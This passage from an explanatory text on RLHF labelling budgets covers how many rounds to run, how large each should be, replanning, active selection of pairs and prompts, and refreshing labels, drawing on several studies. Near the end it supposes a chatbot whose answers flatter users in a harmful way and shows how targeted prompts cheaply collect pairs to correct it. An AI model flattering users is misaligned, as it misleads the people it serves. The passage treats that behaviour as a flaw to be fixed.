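To estimate b, the team can train one model on all its labels and another on a random half. The difference in quality is about b ln 2. To estimate a, the team needs two finished rounds. It trains one model on labels from the first round only and another on the same number of labels, half from each round, much as Bai and colleagues did with their three stages.

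Neither estimate will be precise. Suppose doubling the labels really adds four points of win rate and doubling the rounds adds one. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about three points, so the team might measure a gain of anywhere from zero to four points from doubling the rounds. Even if the team knew b exactly, its estimate of the best number of rounds could be anywhere from one to eight.

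The model also fails for very large budgets. It gives 33 rounds for $5 million, but Gao and colleagues' logarithmic relationship can't hold indefinitely. The model also assumes that labels from every round are equally useful, which is wrong if the first round is too small to teach the model being trained anything.

### How large should each round be?

The table shows four ways to split 80,000 labels into three rounds, with scores from two formulas in earlier sections, ignoring constants. The first formula gives the worst-case cumulative regret of a bandit learner. The second, from Kim and colleagues, gives the distance left between the final policy and the target, calculated here with a starting distance of 5 and a coverage number of 10,000.

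| Schedule | Round sizes | Worst-case regret | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit theory | 630; 15,300; 64,100 | 630 | 0.82 |
| Vendor's ramp-up | 10,000; 25,000; 45,000 | 10,000 | 0.43 |
| Equal rounds | 26,700 each | 26,700 | 0.049 |
| Preference theory | 35,000; 14,000; 31,000 | 35,000 | 0.045 |

The two scores rank the schedules in opposite orders. In a bandit problem, every poor choice counts as a loss, so the learner should commit little before it sees any results. A team with paid raters cares mainly about the distance left at the end, and 630 labels are too few to include enough of the rare good answers.

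A large first round is risky while raters are still learning the task, so vendors start small. If a team buys 35,000 labels at $5 each and then finds that its instructions were confusing, it may have wasted $175,000.

A pilot can solve most of this problem. Raters label perhaps 1,000 pairs, and the team reads their disagreements and fixes the instructions. Raters then label a large first round of answers from the same model. The pilot costs much less than a round because the team doesn't retrain anything before moving on.

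The ranking in the last column also depends on the coverage number, which nobody knows in advance. If it were 1,000 instead of 10,000, the vendor's first 10,000 labels would be more than enough, and the ramp-up would do slightly better than equal rounds (0.025 against 0.032). Equal rounds are close to the best in both cases, so they seem a sensible default.

The only direct experiment on round sizes can't settle how a fixed budget should be split. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B for three iterations on 30,000 prompts, with the preference model PairRM as the rater. The figures are win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0.

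| Prompts per iteration | Judged by PairRM | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000; 10,000; 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 each | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000; 10,000; 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

Yang and colleagues recommend spending more of the budget in the early iterations. But AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of two to three points, and the whole spread in results could be due to chance. The model had also already had a round of DPO on 10,000 existing examples before the test, which probably made the size of the next round less important.

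### Replanning after each round

A team learns about its costs and its model in every round, so it has little reason to fix the whole schedule at the start. Che and Namkoong (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation at Scale*, developed a simple method of replanning called residual horizon optimisation. They study a bandit problem with a few large batches, in which only the final choice counts. For each option i, the experimenter has an estimate μ_i of its average reward and a standard deviation σ_i that describes the uncertainty. Before each batch, the method works as follows:

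1. Add up all the samples left in the budget, n.
2. Pretend that one fixed split, with a share p_i for each option, will apply to all of them.
3. Find the split that gives the highest expected value for whichever option looks best at the end.
4. Use that split for the next batch only, then update the estimates and plan again.

Step 3 maximises the average of

max over i of [ μ_i + Z_i × √( σ_i⁴ p_i n / (s² + σ_i² p_i n) ) ]

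where s² is the variance of the noise in one sample and each Z_i is a standard normal variable. The square root measures how far the estimate for option i is likely to move once its samples arrive. Suppose the options are finished models and a team is unsure of one model's win rate by three points. Its estimate will typically move by 1.5 points after 100 comparisons, 2.7 after 1,000 and 3.0 after 10,000. The last 9,000 comparisons are therefore unlikely to change the decision, and the method spends them on other models.

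The method spreads its samples widely when many batches are left, then concentrates on the few options that could still be the best when only one is left. If rewards averaged over a batch are close to normally distributed, it does at least as well on average as an equal split, because the equal split is one of the plans it compares.

Che and Namkoong tested the replanning method against nine others in 640 simulated settings, and it came first in 493 (77%). In their baseline setting, with ten options and 100 samples per batch, the gap between its final choice and the best option was 59% of the gap under an equal split. For Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, the figure was 70%. With five times as much noise, the replanning method's figure rose to 79%, so replanning helps less when each batch reveals little. More elaborate methods designed to account for their own later replanning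 usually did worse, partly because they were hard to train.

The method determines what to sample, but the experimenter still has to choose the number and size of the batches. It assumes the options stay the same, so it is better suited to choosing among ten finished models than among a series of retrained ones.

A team can still apply the same habit to the cost model. Suppose it planned three rounds of about 27,000 labels, but the first round cost $60,000 to run instead of $30,000, leaving $305,000. At the new cost, two more rounds would bring the total to 64,000 labels, while a single round of 49,000 would bring it to 76,000. With b = 4a, the single round is now the better choice under the model.

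### Choosing pairs when no feedback arrives

A team has to choose all the pairs in a round before any labels come back. If it picks the pairs with the highest reward-model uncertainty, it may fill the round with near-duplicates, because the uncertainty about one pair doesn't fall until raters have labelled a similar one.

Software can avoid this by adding each chosen pair to the matrix V from linear bandits before picking the next. In the simplest case, the novelty of an exact duplicate falls from 1 to 0.71 after the first copy and to 0.58 after the second, so the software picks a different pair.

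*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind over six rounds of 300 labels. Each label covers one objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The method chooses the first round at random. After that, it scores each possible label by multiplying its novelty by the gap between the policy's preference and a second model's prediction of the rater's preference. It therefore skips labels that would only confirm what the policy already does.

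The table shows average reward on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, with reward models as the raters. ActiveDPO and APO are earlier selection methods.

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.37 | 8.27 | 9.42 |
| ActiveDPO | 8.56 | 5.46 | 9.31 |
| APO | 8.61 | 7.87 | 8.98 |
| Vu and colleagues' method | 10.72 | 8.71 | 9.66 |

The new method had the highest average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but on the other two datasets it beat random choice by less than one point on scores of roughly 68 to 80. For a labelling team, it matters more that random choice beat both earlier methods for every model on PKU-SafeRLHF. Vu and colleagues also tried leaving out pairs on which the objectives disagreed, such as a helpful but harmful answer paired with a safe but useless one. This lowered the reward in all nine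 combinations, so a team shouldn't discard such pairs as noise.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that their selection method gave no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs. The method first picked the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gap in quality. They tested it on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

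The extra time matters less to a team whose raters need weeks for each round, but the team would still need some benefit to justify the work. Oh and colleagues found a benefit in a case where training was prone to collapse. When they trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness with a safety reward model as the judge, some runs with random selection collapsed, which lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points. With active selection, the score barely changed. They tested only one active selection method, so their result doesn't rule out the others.

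### Should the two answers be close in quality?

Studies disagree about which pairs of answers to label. Yang and colleagues had the model write eight answers to each prompt, which makes 28 possible pairs, and chose the pair with the smallest gap in predicted reward. This worked better than choosing at random, and choosing the largest gap worked worst. Over three iterations, small-gap selection kept improving the model, while random selection eventually made it worse.

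They also found that three iterations with 5,000 selected pairs each did better than a single iteration with all 30,000 prompts, a comparison that is rare in this literature. This suggests that fresh answers can make up for having fewer labels. But the three-iteration version also dropped the half of the pairs with the largest gaps, so better selection might explain some of the difference.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 open models, used a reward model with uncertainty estimates to pick two answers per prompt, and had a large language model compare them. They retrained the reward model after each batch. The best results came from two methods that looked for pairs with a large predicted gap between the answers. These methods matched or beat datasets built without active selection, using as little as one sixth as many labels.

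The results probably disagree largely because the answers came from different sources. When one policy writes all eight answers, a large predicted gap often means that the policy can already distinguish the better answer from the worse one. When 30 models of very different ability write the answers, a large gap gives a clear example of good and bad writing. Both experiments used labels from an automated judge. Human raters find close pairs hard to judge, as Llama 2's near-ties showed, so selecting pairs with small gaps might work less well with people.

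ActiveUltraFeedback also shows how a team can sample from several policies to widen coverage within a round, but the other models need to be good. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling both answers from the current policy with sampling one from the previous policy and one from the starting model. After three rounds, the win rate was 92.5% with the current policy's answers and 91.7% with the mixture. The mixture probably made many of the comparisons too easy.

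Their main method rewards the policy for answers unlike those already compared. After three rounds it reached a win rate of 74.1% on held-out prompts, against 72.5% for ordinary DPO. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) gives one reason such gains can be small. It proves that, under the usual KL penalty, training with a common kind of exploration bonus leads to the same policies as training without it. It also proposes a corrected bonus that favours answers the starting model rarely writes.

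### Which prompts should raters see?

Choosing which prompts to label may matter most for rare requests. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that the error can stay large when prompts are chosen at random and the budget is small compared with the pool of prompts. In their example, one unusual prompt depends on a feature that no other prompt tests. If the pool has a million prompts and the team labels 80,000 at random, it has a 92% chance of missing that one. Their method, APO, picks the most uncertain prompt and response pair each time, and its error shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of labels.

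That guarantee concerns the worst prompt in the pool, so it can hold even though APO did poorly on average in Vu and colleagues' test. It would matter to a company if the unusual prompt were a request for dangerous medical advice, but much less if it were a request for a limerick.

Software can also group similar prompts and decide how many to take from each group. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) favour groups in which the policy still gives a high probability to the losing answer, and add a bonus for groups they have rarely sampled. They got similar results with a third of the computation. A reward model labelled their pairs, so they didn't measure savings in human labels, but a team could use the same rule between rounds to choose its next prompts.

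Random selection often beats more sophisticated methods, so a cautious team would choose most of its pairs at random, remove near-duplicates, and reserve a smaller share for rare or high-stakes prompts. It can test another method by using it to choose half the pairs in one round, choosing the other half at random, and training a separate model on each half.

### What forces another round?

A team may need another round even when its model has stopped improving on the existing labels. Improvement can stall because different people label different batches inconsistently, which is partly why Yang and colleagues used a reward model as the rater.

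If the team has changed its instructions, it can check how much the change matters before paying to replace old labels. Raters judge some old pairs again, half under the old instructions and half under the new. The old-instructions half provides a baseline, because raters disagree even when the instructions stay the same, about 27% of the time in InstructGPT's case. If the new instructions reverse the right answer for 10% of pairs, disagreement with the old labels rises only to about 32%. Detecting that reliably takes roughly 1,500 pairs in each half. Checking only the pairs that the new wording affects is cheaper, because reversals will be much more common among them.

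Users also change what they ask for and what they like. If a model loses d points of win rate per month as its labels go out of date, each point is worth v dollars a month, and a new round costs R in total and fully restores the loss, the cheapest interval between rounds is

√(2R / (v × d)) months

If a round costs $80,000 and each point is worth $10,000 a month, the best interval between rounds is four months when the model loses one point a month and two months when it loses four. When a model keeps losing points, the number of rounds depends on how long the product is in use, even if a theorem guarantees fast convergence.

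A team can measure d by keeping one version of its model unchanged and comparing it with the same fixed rival every month on that month's prompts. The drop in accuracy of CharacterFlywheel's reward model can't be used to measure d, because the policy and product were changing too.

Some failures are noticed only after release. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user in a harmful way. Among 10,000 random pairs, about 200 would contain one flattering answer and one honest one. If the team writes prompts that trigger the flattery half the time, it can get 200 such pairs from only 400 comparisons. At $5 per comparison, the labels then cost $2,000 instead of $50,000. Most of the remaining expense is in running the round, so it makes sense to fix several failures in the same one.

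A team can plan for this by holding some money back. In the main example, $40,000 would pay for one extra round with 2,000 targeted labels. The remaining $460,000 would still cover three ordinary rounds, with 74,000 labels instead of 82,000.
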